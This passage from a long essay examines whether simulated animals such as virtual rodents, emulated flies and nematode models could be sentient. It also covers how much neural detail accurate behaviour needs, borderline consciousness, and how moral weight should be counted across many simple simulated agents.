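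Pain in real animals, by contrast, changes what they do straight away as well as what they learn. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025), a review of models of movement, suggests that nerve fibres carrying dopamine to the motor cortex may serve as the reward. If so, an animal's reward signal acts inside the brain that controls the movement. A functionalist can find no state in the stumbling virtual rodent that does the job of pain. If anything felt the reward, it would have to be the whole training system, including the critic and all 4,000 copies, and it is hard to see why that system would have a rat's feelings.

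It would also be hard to say whether the feeling was good or bad. As Almani and colleagues explain, the older theory of optimal control uses costs where reinforcement learning uses rewards, so an engineer can describe the same training as increasing a reward or reducing a cost. But where the designers set zero matters, because attempts can end early. If they subtracted 1 from each of the four matching rewards, a perfect match would score zero and every mistake would score below zero, so the network could do best by failing at once. With the actual rewards, it does better by keeping going. Tomasik's test treats bad experiences as those an agent tries to escape, so this is a slight reason to think that the training isn't unpleasant, if it feels like anything.

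Part of the 2019 rodent's network, which Merel and colleagues call the core, learned only by predicting future reward. The finished rodent uses the core's output to choose its movements. The activity of most units in the core changes over one to ten seconds, and the researchers think these units probably represent the rodent's situation and reward. If anything in these animals resembles a feeling that things are going well or badly, it is the 2019 rodent's core.

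But a chess program also estimates how well it is doing and uses the estimate to choose its moves, and few people think it enjoys winning. A researcher could learn more by putting the core into the state it normally has when reward is far away. If the rodent then became less willing to take risks in several unrelated tasks, the state would have the generality that Anderson and Adolphs expect of emotions.

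### What the four views imply

People who think no digital simulation can be sentient would say the same of a better-trained virtual rat, because it would still have no metabolism and run on an ordinary computer. Signals in the virtual fly's controllers travel only forwards, so according to integrated information theory, even a physical circuit with the same connections would have a φ of zero and would not be conscious. A physical version of the rodent's recurrent network might have a φ above zero.

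None of these virtual animals copies a real animal's fine-grained organisation, so Chalmers's principle gives no reason to expect them to have feelings. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the virtual rodent is a simulation of a rat's movements, not an emulation of its brain.

The evidence from functional architecture is more mixed. The 2024 rodent's network has learned how its commands move its body, so it arguably meets the embodiment indicator on Butlin, Long and colleagues' list, and its best versions have feedback. The 2019 rodent pursues goals, and its core combines vision with information from the body. But the core sends nothing back to the parts that process vision and touch, so it isn't a global workspace. Neither rodent has a mechanism for checking whether its perceptions are reliable.

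Tomasik would probably give these animals a little moral weight, and more while they are learning than after training. The fly's walking controller needed about 100 million updates, so even a very small weight for each update could add up.

### Does brain-like activity count as evidence?

The virtual rodent's network matches rat neurons even though nobody adjusted it to resemble a brain. This makes the match more informative than BAAIWorm's match with worm neurons, which its designers produced by tuning. But the statistical model combines many of the network's units to predict each rat neuron, so no single unit corresponds to a particular neuron. Aldarondo and colleagues also accept that some combination of movement measurements should predict the neurons equally well, and say their network has, in effect, found one.

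The similarity probably arose because the network and the brain solve the same problem, moving a rat's body. Sentience might arise in the same way if feelings are a good solution to some problem that animals face, because a network trained on that problem might acquire them without anyone planning it. This seems to be the best reason to take trained virtual animals seriously, but it applies only if the training includes the right problem. Working out joint forces is not a promising candidate, because people do it constantly without noticing. Someone reaching for a cup may feel their arm move, but they don't feel themselves calculating the force at the elbow. A network without feelings should show the same match with motor neurons, so the match barely changes the odds that the virtual rodent is sentient.

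Training a virtual rodent that had to look after itself would be more revealing. Its energy could run down, hard falls could weaken its joints, and it could earn reward only for finding food. Researchers could compare its network's activity with recordings from injured rats, before and after a painkiller, in brain regions linked to how unpleasant pain is. If the network predicted the activity of those neurons better than measurements of limping and resting did, that would be stronger evidence than a match in the motor cortex. However, a network that kept track of injuries without feeling them might pass the same test.

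## Does accurate animal behaviour require neuron-level detail?

The virtual rodent moves much like a real rat, although nobody copied any of a rat's neurons to make it. Someone who wants only lifelike movement therefore has no reason to simulate a brain, but some other uses of simulated animals need much more detail.

### What people want from simulated animals

Ecologists can forecast populations without simulating individual animals. In *Emergent Global Patterns of Ecosystem Structure and Function*, Harfoot, Newbold and colleagues (2014) introduced the Madingley model, which they call the first attempt to represent the biology and behaviour of all individual organisms globally. *Species Richness and Speciation Rates for all Terrestrial Animals* explains that the model divides the world into a grid and sorts animals into 19 groups by diet, body temperature and way of reproducing. Tracking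 every animal would take too much computing power, so the program groups identical animals from the same place into a "cohort". It might store 10,000 small plant-eaters as one body mass and the number 10,000. If predators kill 2% of them, the program lowers the number to 9,800 without simulating the death of any particular animal.

The Madingley model includes only animals heavier than 10 micrograms, according to *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations*. This excludes adult *C. elegans*, which weigh about 2 to 6 micrograms, judging by the body volume that Zanichelli and colleagues give. Ecologists have still used the model to study real problems, such as habitat loss and fragmentation in *Synergistic impacts of habitat loss and fragmentation on model ecosystems*.

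Madingley is less suitable for recording evolution. *Predictive systems ecology* describes its predictions for the whole biosphere as simple but realistic, and suggests that evolutionary change would probably be hard to add. Natural selection works on differences between individuals, and Madingley treats the members of a cohort as identical. Individuals that differ can still be very simple. In Avida, a program for studying evolution, each organism is a short piece of code that copies itself and has no nervous system. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues gave these organisms extra computing time for performing logical operations. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations, and the researchers could trace every mutation that led to it.

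The least detailed model that produces realistic movement is usually a trained or hand-designed controller in a simulated body. NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly, walks, grooms and flies by sight using control methods inspired by biology. Its developers plan to eventually connect it to a model of neurons, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

A simulated world made for entertainment only needs animals that players find believable. A few rules are often enough for that, but designers sometimes add more detail. In the 1996 game *Creatures*, each "norn" had about 1,000 artificial neurons, more than three times as many as a nematode has, and simulated reward and punishment chemicals that changed the connections between them. The game's designer, Steve Grand, didn't copy this network from any animal. The programmers who wired a fly's connectome to *Doom* didn't need neurons to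 make an entertaining game either. A simulation's purpose is therefore only a rough guide to how much detail it will have.

Studies of drugs and lesions (damage to part of a brain) need the most detail, because a model must include neurons before researchers can remove them. Shiu and colleagues' fly model can predict what happens when researchers silence a particular neuron because each of its neurons corresponds to a real one. Schons hopes that such models will help researchers choose which neurons or brain areas to target in mental-health treatment, and thinks they might reveal which patterns of firing cause "life in misery or bliss". If Chalmers is right, a model accurate enough to reveal this might well feel misery or bliss itself.

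### When a coarse model is enough

An animal's behaviour can be much simpler than its nervous system. In 2008 Greg Stephens and colleagues filmed worms crawling freely and measured the angle θ of the body at each point s along its length. They found that they could describe almost any posture by adding four basic shapes in different amounts:

θ(s) ≈ a₁u₁(s) + a₂u₂(s) + a₃u₃(s) + a₄u₄(s)

A worm's shape at any moment can be approximated by adding together four fixed shapes, u₁ to u₄, in amounts a₁ to a₄ that change as the worm moves. These four amounts account for 95% of the variation in the worms' shape. The first two produce the wave that travels along a crawling worm, and the third bends the body into a turn. The researchers worked out partial rules for how the amounts change over time, and they could steer a living worm by timing small pulses of heat to match its current shape.

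An animator could draw a convincing crawling worm from four numbers that describe how its body bends, without simulating any neurons. A complete simulation would also need rules that make the worm turn towards food and away from danger, and nobody knows how many.

Even when a model does have neurons, they need not be accurate to produce accurate behaviour. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) studied a small circuit that produces a steady rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, each with different connection strengths and cell properties. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm like a real animal's. Some of these had almost identical rhythms but very different connection strengths.

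The rhythm is easier to simulate because any of 450,000 circuits would produce it. For the same reason, a simulation that produces the correct rhythm is poor evidence that its circuit matches the animal's. The same problem applies to the Hiroshima team's virtual worm.

### When a coarse model fails

Two models can make the same predictions in ordinary conditions but different ones when something changes. Suppose a muscle's activity is the sum of signals from neurons A and B. In one model A contributes 3 and B contributes 1, and in another A contributes 1 and B contributes 3, so both give a total of 4. If an experimenter removes A, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3. A modeller who has measured only the total with both neurons intact can't tell which model is right.

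Animals that behave alike can have neural circuits that differ in ways that show only when the circuits are disturbed. In 2014 Akira Sakurai and colleagues cut a connection in the brains of sea slugs that had all swum normally. Some then swam almost as well as before and others much worse, depending on the strength of a synapse that had varied between the animals without visibly affecting their swimming before the injury. The crab's stomach rhythm keeps its pattern as the animal warms up, but at extreme temperatures it breaks down in different ways in different crabs. A simulation meant to copy one individual animal would therefore need more detail than one meant to copy its species.

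Drugs pose a similar problem. The anti-parasite drug ivermectin paralyses nematodes by opening a particular kind of ion channel, but the four-number description of a worm's posture contains nothing for the drug to act on. A modeller could add a rule that ivermectin stops the numbers changing, but that would only record a known effect. To predict the effect of a new drug, the modeller would need to know which cells it acts on and how. The model could represent each neuron's sensitivity to the drug with one number instead of simulating every channel.

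It is harder to say how much detail unfamiliar situations require. The simulated fly that plays *Beat Saber* fails at songs it wasn't trained on, but a controller trained on thousands of songs might not. A report on the brain's computing power from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than that it is strictly required. Similarly, a coarse model that works shows that the task doesn't require simulating neurons, but if the model fails, a better coarse model might still work.

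### What a simulated brain costs

Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a fairly simple model neuron, with its synapses, needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations per second. The figures for the worm and fly below are his estimates multiplied by the number of neurons. The computing and memory figures for the mouse and human come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025).

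| Animal | Neurons | Operations per second | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 302 | 0.3–3 billion | 0.3–30 megabytes | A small part of one graphics processor |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.14–1.4 trillion | 0.14–14 gigabytes | A gaming computer |
| Mouse | 70 million | 5–10 quadrillion | 1–2 terabytes | About 20 graphics processors |
| Human | 86 billion | About 10 quintillion | 1–3 petabytes | About 20,000 graphics processors |

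The computing figures are rough. The full report also gives about 0.1 quadrillion operations per second for the mouse, 50 to 100 times lower than the website's figure. The lower figure better fits the report's estimate of 0.3 to 4 million operations per second for each mouse neuron.

More detailed simulations need far more computing power. Simulating a point neuron takes about 4,000 to 40,000 operations per second, not counting its synapses, which often take most of the computing. A neuron with realistic ion channels takes from a few hundred thousand to more than a million. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and at most a few millionths, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

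Processor speed is often not the main limit on brain simulations. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the processors had to wait for data from one another. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to simulating worms and flies. Schons thinks the main difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's properties correctly, as the worm models show.

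Computing power still matters to someone who wants to simulate a whole world. If each of the world's ten billion billion insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, insects would have about 2,000 times as many neurons as all living people. Simplifying the insects would therefore save far more computing power than simplifying the people.

### Adding detail only where someone looks

In his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom suggested that a simulator could save computing power by including only enough detail to stop the simulated world's inhabitants noticing anything wrong. The simulator could leave out the microscopic structure of most objects and fill it in when someone was about to look through a microscope. Some of the people could be "shadow-people", simulated just well enough to convince everyone else.

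Bostrom was writing about simulated people, but his idea also applies to animals. Many video games draw distant trees in less detail than nearby ones. Similarly, a simulation could treat a beetle deep in a forest as one of the 10,000 in a cohort. The program could give the beetle a body and a controller when a child picks it up, and add neurons when a biologist puts an electrode in its head. A beetle that follows a few rules might need 1,000 operations per second, while one with as many neurons as a fly would need at least 140 billion. The simulator could therefore run 140 million simple beetles with the computation needed for one detailed beetle.

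The new neurons would have to be consistent with everything people had already seen the beetle do. Prinz and colleagues' result suggests that this might be easier than it sounds, because many different circuits could fit the same history. It would be harder if the biologist had spent weeks training the beetle, since the program would need to have kept a record of what the beetle learned.

A simulation could add neurons to an animal only while someone examines it. If only neuron-level copies can feel, a beetle might begin to feel when a biologist inserted an electrode and stop when she removed it. An animal dying where nobody could see it might feel nothing. The biologist would find neurons in every beetle she examined, so she would wrongly conclude that all beetles had them. This matters for estimates of how much suffering a simulated world would contain, because nearly all of its animals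 could lack neurons at any moment.

### The work that feelings do

So far, the makers of a simulation seem free to leave feelings out by leaving neurons out. But if feelings help to control what animals do, a simulation that behaves like an animal in enough situations may have to include them:

1. In sentient animals, feelings help to control behaviour.
2. A simulation that behaves correctly in enough new situations must reproduce the effects of that control.
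3. In practice, it can do this only by including something that does the same work.
4. Whatever does the same work as a feeling is a feeling.

If all four claims are true, an accurate enough simulation of a sentient animal is sentient, whether or not it has any neurons. The number of situations the simulation can handle then matters more than how detailed it is.

Some good evidence supports the first claim. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people with leprosy, wanted to protect patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. His team made gloves and socks with sensors that sounded an alarm when the pressure became dangerous. Patients often ignored the alarm, so the team replaced it with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. The patients then switched the device off when they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. Pain normally makes people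 protect themselves, partly because they can't switch it off, but information about damage was not enough to make these patients do so.

But Brand's results don't show that the protection has to involve a feeling. An engineer could connect the sensors directly to a robot's motors and give the robot no way to disconnect them. People also control many movements, such as reaching for a cup, without feeling how they do it. The first claim could therefore be true of how a rat treats an injury but not of how it walks, or true of rats but not of worms.

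The psychologist Neal Miller's 1959 argument about thirst supports the third claim. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes without water, eats dry food or receives an injection of salt solution. It then drinks more, works harder for water and tolerates more bitter quinine in it. A modeller who links each cause directly to each effect needs 3 × 3 = 9 rules. If every cause instead changes one "thirst" variable that produces the effects, 3 + 3 = 6 rules are enough. With ten causes and ten effects, the numbers are 100 and 20. The thirst variable also lets the modeller add a new cause with a single rule and get all ten effects right.

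This is a good reason to include a central state in a simulation, but that state can be very simple, like the single quantity in Gibson and Anderson's model of a frightened fly. An accurate simulation of a rat's injury would need a more complex state that competes with hunger, disturbs sleep, helps the rat learn what to avoid, and weakens when the rat takes a painkiller, including one it has never had before. The more of these effects the simulated state has, the harder it is for a functionalist to say what it lacks. This argument would not persuade Seth or Tononi, who reject the fourth claim.

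### How a simulation could avoid feeling

The simplest way for a simulation to match animal behaviour without feelings is to leave out the situations in which feelings matter. The Madingley ecosystem model can omit pain because the death rates that ecologists measure already include its effects on real animals. Similarly, when the virtual rodent copies a recording, it reproduces movements that a real animal has already made.

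The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a real animal's, even if it works differently inside. Schons says that all current brain models fail it. But a virtual rat could pass a version limited to mazes and obstacles without having anything like pain. Linssen and Koene similarly define the fidelity of an emulation by how well its behaviour matches the original's on a set of tests. To help answer questions about sentience, these tests would have to include injuries, illness, painkillers and difficult choices.

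A table listing what to do after every possible history of sensory signals could never be built, though in principle it would pass any behavioural test without anything in it playing the role of a feeling. If an animal receives one of 1,000 possible signals ten times a second, a table covering one minute needs 1,000⁶⁰⁰ entries, a 1 followed by 1,800 zeros. A real program has to find patterns and use them to handle new cases.

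A large predictive model could reproduce an animal's behaviour accurately without working like its brain. Schons compares language models, which imitate human writing without a brain's architecture, to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or muscles. Suppose a company trained a large network on millions of hours of recordings of rats, until it could predict what a rat would do next in almost any situation. To predict this well, the network might have to represent whether the rat was in pain. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly the best choices under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. If something similar holds for predicting animal behaviour, the network would need a model of the causes and effects of pain.

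A system can model pain without being in pain. A vet who sees a dog limping can predict that it will refuse to climb the stairs, but the vet's own leg doesn't hurt. The network might likewise represent the rat's pain without feeling it, so accurate prediction alone gives little reason to think that the network suffers. This is the most serious weakness in the argument based on the role feelings play in behaviour.

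The comparison is less convincing once the network controls a simulated rat. The network's representation of pain would make the rat guard its leg, stop eating and look for relief, whereas the vet's prediction doesn't move the dog. A functionalist could say that the simulated rat is in pain even though the network as a whole isn't. It is unclear whether that is right, because the same network might control a healthy rat a moment later.

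Researchers could at least test whether the representation plays the same role as pain. They could weaken it inside the network and see whether the simulated rat guards its leg less, eats more and stops seeking painkillers, all at once. If each behaviour depended on a separate part of the network, the network would be imitating each one separately. If they all depended on one state, researchers could then feed the network a recording of a different injured rat while the simulated rat was healthy. If the recording activated the same state but the simulated rat carried on eating, the network could represent another animal's pain separately from the state of the rat it controls. If the simulated rat started limping, the network would be failing to separate the two.

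## Does moral status rise by degrees or begin at a threshold?

A programmer can add detail to a simulated animal a little at a time, so there is no obvious point at which the animal would start to matter morally. Its moral status might increase gradually as detail is added, or it might begin when one extra neuron made the animal sentient.

### Four things that could change

Suppose a programmer starts with the agent-based fly that has only an energy score and turns it step by step into a copy of every neuron in a real fly. Four things might change along the way.

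| What might change | What it would mean for the bitten fly |
|---|---|
| Probability of sentience | People become surer that the fly feels the bite, though in fact it either does or doesn't |
| Whether there is a definite fact | At some stages it is neither true nor false that the fly feels anything |
| Amount of experience | The fly definitely feels the bite, faintly at first and more strongly later |
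| Moral weight | The same amount of pain counts for more |

A 10% chance that a simulated fly is fully sentient is easy to confuse with the fly being 10% sentient, because both come to 0.1 in a calculation. The difference matters when there are many copies. If 1,000 identical simulated flies each have a tenth of a real fly's experience, together they have as much experience as 100 real flies. If there is instead a 10% chance that this kind of fly is sentient, either all 1,000 are sentient or none are.

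The amount of experience is hard to define. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether two equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are, and whether the length of a pain should be measured in clock time or felt time. A program can run faster than the animal it copies, so a simulated fly might go through a minute of pain in six seconds of clock time.

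### The case for a sharp start

Many people think consciousness is either present or absent. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, grants that experience can be more or less intense, but argues that a creature with even the faintest experience is definitely conscious. If so, a fly at an early stage might have very little experience, but it couldn't be a borderline case of consciousness.

The philosopher Michael Antony defends the same conclusion in *Are Our Concepts Conscious State and Conscious Creature Vague* (2008). "Bald" is vague, and we can understand its borderline cases by imagining a row of men with less and less hair. Antony argues that we can't imagine a similar row leading up to consciousness, because nothing corresponds to the hair. A point of view can't come in amounts that fall short of consciousness, because having one already makes a creature conscious. The number of neurons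 can vary by degrees, but our ordinary concept of consciousness doesn't imply that neurons are what matter.

Simon makes a related argument that consciousness has no borderline cases. If a man is borderline tall, anyone who understands the word "tall" can see why from his height. Simon thinks every borderline case must have a description that shows why it is borderline. But a physical description of the half-finished fly won't do this, because we can imagine a "zombie", a creature that fits the description exactly but has no experience. Mentioning faint or confused feelings won't work either, because a fly with faint feelings is already conscious.

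*Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), also by Antony, argues that if the concept of consciousness is both sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism and several rival theories are false, because they tie consciousness to complicated physical or functional properties that have borderline cases. Someone who expects a simulated fly to feel because it works like a real one therefore can't easily say that its feelings began at an exact point.

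The philosopher Michael Tye holds that consciousness has no borderline cases, although its physical basis is gradual. His 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, tries to reconcile these claims. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tye thinks that all matter, down to single particles, has a simple property he calls consciousness*. A creature is conscious when its particles pass this property on to inner states that represent the world and are "poised" to guide what it does. The reviewer objects that, as Tye admits, it can be unclear whether an animal's states are poised in this way, so borderline cases return. This seems right, and a half-finished simulated fly with a few working connections between eye and leg would be a good example.

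### The case for borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious things from nonconscious ones, or some cases are in between. Most people reject the first two, so he concentrates on the sharp line.

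He points out that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. In global workspace theory, for example, information can reach more or fewer parts of the brain. A sharp line could still exist if consciousness appeared suddenly, as ice does when water freezes. But freezing changes many of water's properties at once, and nobody sees a similar change when people fall asleep, go under anaesthetic or develop before birth. If consciousness switched on while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would seem to do almost nothing.

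The sudden change could be tiny, like going from no money to one penny. Schwitzgebel then asks which animal has only that much consciousness. A lizard sees a detailed scene, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a single grey dot. Ants and snails also have fairly rich senses. Looking for something with so little consciousness leads to systems as simple as a thermostat, which most people don't consider conscious.

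The main reason for rejecting the idea of borderline experience is that nobody can imagine what one would be like. Schwitzgebel thinks it makes no sense to demand that we imagine one, because a borderline state isn't definitely like anything, so anyone who succeeds in imagining what it is like has imagined the wrong state. He likens people who make this demand to a schoolchild who rejects the square root of −1 because nobody can count that many sheep. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that many people in the nineteenth century would have said that a thing either has the vital force or doesn't, but biologists now accept viruses as borderline cases of life.

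Simulated animals could easily be borderline cases of consciousness. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel notes that an artificial system can send information to only some of its parts. In the agent-based fly with a workspace, a programmer could let the damage message reach three of the five modules, or reach all five at half strength. Even someone certain that global workspace theory is true might then be unable to say whether the fly was conscious.

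Adding detail to a simulated animal won't necessarily settle whether it is conscious because, as Birch suggests, it may be unclear which property the word "consciousness" refers to. The philosopher David Papineau compares it to a word for whale oil, which might or might not cover a petroleum product that looks and works the same. A programmer could check whether an emulated fly had enough connections, but adding more would not settle whether "conscious" applies to software.

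The case for borderline consciousness is stronger than the case against it for those who think sentience depends on how a system is organised, since organisation comes in degrees. It is less persuasive to those who reject that premise, as Antony might. Accepting borderline consciousness also leaves open how much a borderline animal should count. Simon thinks borderline moral status probably makes sense only if borderline consciousness does, and Schwitzgebel leaves the ethics to his readers.

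### A fraction of an experience

The amount of experience might vary even if the experience feels the same. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two identical brains in identical pain have two pains rather than one. Otherwise, copying a brain in agony would do no harm, and torturing someone would be less bad if an exact copy of their brain existed in a distant galaxy.

He then supposes that a computer made of copper wire runs a program that has experiences, and splits the computer in two:

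1. Signals pass along each wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a flat surface running along the middle of every wire, which changes nothing.
3. Someone slides a sheet of insulation into that position, so that current can no longer cross from one half of a wire to the other.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the halves apart.

At the start there is one stream of experience, and at the end there are two. The change must come when the insulation divides the computer into two halves, because from then on altering one half's input would change only that half. If the insulation is faulty and lets each signal across with probability P, there is one computer when P is 1 and two when P is 0. Bostrom suggests that for values of P in between, the number of experiences could be between one and two.

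The same thing could happen in a single computer with unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 only if both inputs are 1, and Bostrom describes one that gives the right output 99% of the time. A calculation with 1,000 such steps would run without error about once in 23,000 attempts, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. In that run, every gate gives the same output as a reliable gate would.

Bostrom imagines a computer running a program that would have experiences if the computer's logic gates were reliable. If the gates gave random outputs, the program could run perfectly only by luck, and Bostrom thinks the computer wouldn't really be running it at all. He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that the amount of experience falls gradually as the gates become less reliable. A computer might produce 0.85 of a mind. The amount of pain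 could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 units without the pain feeling any different, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

Bostrom gives no formula. A simple one would measure how far a gate's reliability p is above a coin toss:

quantity = 2p − 1

A gate that is right half the time would then give 0, one that is right 92.5% of the time would give 0.85, and a perfect one would give 1. The formula is invented, and many others would fit his argument equally well.

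Bostrom's argument rarely supports the claim that a noisy emulation of a fly has a fraction of a fly's experience. If the hardware makes mistakes, most runs will make the wrong neurons fire, and the simulated fly will have a different experience or none. If the programmer adds noise on purpose, to imitate the random variation in real neurons, reliable chips still follow the program exactly, so there is no reason to subtract any experience. If the connection strengths are bad guesses, as in current fly models, the chips are reliably running a poor copy. That makes the simulated animal different from a fly, but it isn't a reason to count its experience as a fraction of a fly's.

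Partial copying could matter more, because engineers sometimes run a calculation twice to catch errors. Bostrom thinks that duplicating each gate separately adds no experience if the results merge immediately, since a single gate is too simple to produce any. But if the duplicated circuits run independently for long enough to each have an experience, there are two experiences. So a laboratory that ran its emulated fly on two machines and compared their results once per simulated second might cause almost twice as much pain as one that compared them after every operation.

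Bostrom also uses fractional experience against Chalmers's argument about Joe, a patient with half his neurons replaced by chips. The amount of Joe's experience could shrink while the red he saw stayed bright, so he wouldn't be wrong about how it looked. Chalmers's argument doesn't rule this out. But Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced, so Bostrom's examples don't explain why the amount would shrink.

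Bostrom's proposal is compatible with experience beginning at a sharp threshold. It could be definitely true that a fly has some experience, however small the fraction. One could also say that there is no fact about whether an unreliable computer is running the program. Bostrom treats fractional minds as a way of making the ordinary idea of a mind more precise.

### Equal pain, equal weight?

Even if we knew exactly how much a simulated fly felt, we would still have to decide how much that mattered. Peter Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. On this view, sentience is a threshold, because a creature that isn't sentient has no interests to consider. If the fly is sentient, its pain matters as much as an equal pain in a person. The fly might still count for much less overall, because its pains may be smaller and it has no plans that death would interrupt.

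Shelly Kagan rejects equal consideration in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He argues that creatures with more sophisticated minds have higher moral status, so a person's pain matters more than an equal pain in a mouse. The philosopher David DeGrazia has separated two ideas that people often confuse. A creature might have lower status, so that its interests count for less, or it might simply have smaller interests. Suppose an emulated mouse and a person each have a pain of size 10. Under equal consideration, both pains count as 10. If a mouse has a fifth of a person's status, Kagan's approach counts the mouse's pain as 2.

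Many people's reactions fit the view that moral status comes in degrees. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, notes that the law gives laboratory mice some consideration, and that many people think they owe much more to a dog that has lived with their family for years. That greater duty to the dog may come more from the relationship than from the dog's abilities, though.

The best argument for equal consideration is that intelligence seems irrelevant to how much a burn hurts. Few people think a baby's pain matters less because the baby can't plan or reason. A graded view also raises the unwelcome possibility that beings more capable than us would matter more than we do. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) call it "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that human abilities earn priority over every animal while denying that a more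 capable machine could earn priority over humans.

Neither approach makes moral status rise directly with a simulation's level of detail. Adding molecular detail to a simulated nematode wouldn't make it cleverer, so on Kagan's view its moral status wouldn't rise. Extra detail would matter only if it gave the animal new abilities or made it sentient.

### A million agents and one fly

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these choices. A program contains a million agent-based flies, a thousand flies with trained controllers, and one fly simulated neuron by neuron. A spider bites each fly once. One unit of harm is how bad the bite would be for a fully sentient fly.

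Under the threshold view in this example, only the neuron-level fly is sentient, and its bite counts fully. Under the graded view, an agent-based fly has a weight of 0.0001, a fly with a trained controller 0.01, and the neuron-level fly 0.5. The mixture is for someone who is 80% confident in the threshold view and 20% in the graded view.

| | Number | Threshold view | Graded view | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
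| Agent-based flies | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Flies with trained controllers | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Neuron-level fly | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 1 | 110.5 | 22.9 |

This person thinks the agent-based flies probably don't matter at all, yet those flies make up 87% of the total. Changing one assumption at a time shows why.

| Change to the mixture | Agent-based flies | Trained controllers | Neuron-level fly |
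|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 2 | 0.9 |
| The neuron-level fly has a graded weight of 1, not 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence in the graded view is 1%, not 20% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| An agent-based fly has a graded weight of one ten-millionth | 0.02 | 2 | 0.9 |
| The threshold also admits trained controllers | 20 | 802 | 0.9 |

Better knowledge of the neuron-level fly would barely change the result, because one fly can contribute at most one unit. The result depends on how much weight the simplest agents get and whether the large groups fall above the threshold, because the program multiplies those choices by a thousand or a million. These choices are also the hardest to justify, since small weights like Tomasik's are subjective and nobody has evidence that favours one ten-thousandth over one ten-millionth.

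The mixture also assumes that a unit means the same thing under both views, so the view with more at stake dominates. Suppose the person instead has £100 to spend on the flies and divides it between the views in proportion to their confidence in each. Under the threshold view, all £80 goes to the neuron-level fly. Under the graded view, the £20 is divided in proportion to that view's totals, with about £18.10 going to the agent-based flies, £1.80 to the trained controllers and 9 pence to the neuron-level fly. The single neuron-level fly now receives about 80% of the money, although the person's opinions about the flies have not changed.

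### When tiny weights swamp everything

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make the same point about real insects. If the concern we owe a creature is proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has a millionth of a person's capacity, then the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects together warrant as much concern as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the number alive. Even if there is only a 10% chance that insects are sentient, they still outweigh people by more than a hundred to one, so their welfare might be humanity's most important moral concern.

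One review of Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* and Sebo's *The Moral Circle* argues that both books lead readers towards the conclusion that huge numbers of tiny organisms could outweigh people, but stop short of accepting it. Sebo calls one version the "rebugnant conclusion": if a population of ants would have more total pleasure than a population of people, we should prefer the ants, other things being equal. In "Pascal's bugging", microbes outweigh everyone else because the tiny chance that they are sentient is multiplied by their enormous number.

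Simulated animals make the problem worse, because the same computer could run either one beetle with as many neurons as a fly or about 140 million simple beetles. If each simple beetle has more than one 140-millionth of the detailed beetle's moral weight, the simple beetles together matter more than the detailed one.

Equal consideration doesn't avoid the problem. If ants are sentient and every sentient creature's life has equal weight, a stronger claim than Singer's, then we should save two ants from a runaway trolley rather than one human stranger. Sebo gives the equal-weight view a real chance of being right.

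Sebo accepts the rebugnant conclusion in principle but gives practical reasons to put people first for now. Most insects die young, so a world with more insects might contain more suffering than pleasure. People also have special duties to those close to them, and must look after themselves before they can help others. He favours policies that help people and animals together, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that these reasons could stop applying, and that Sebo expects the best future population to consist mostly of beings unlike us.

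Birch limits the problem by requiring evidence before a creature is considered. He calls a creature a sentience candidate only if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to design precautions for it. Adult insects qualify, but a simulated sheep with an energy score presumably wouldn't. For creatures that qualify, he would let panels of ordinary citizens judge which precautions are proportionate.

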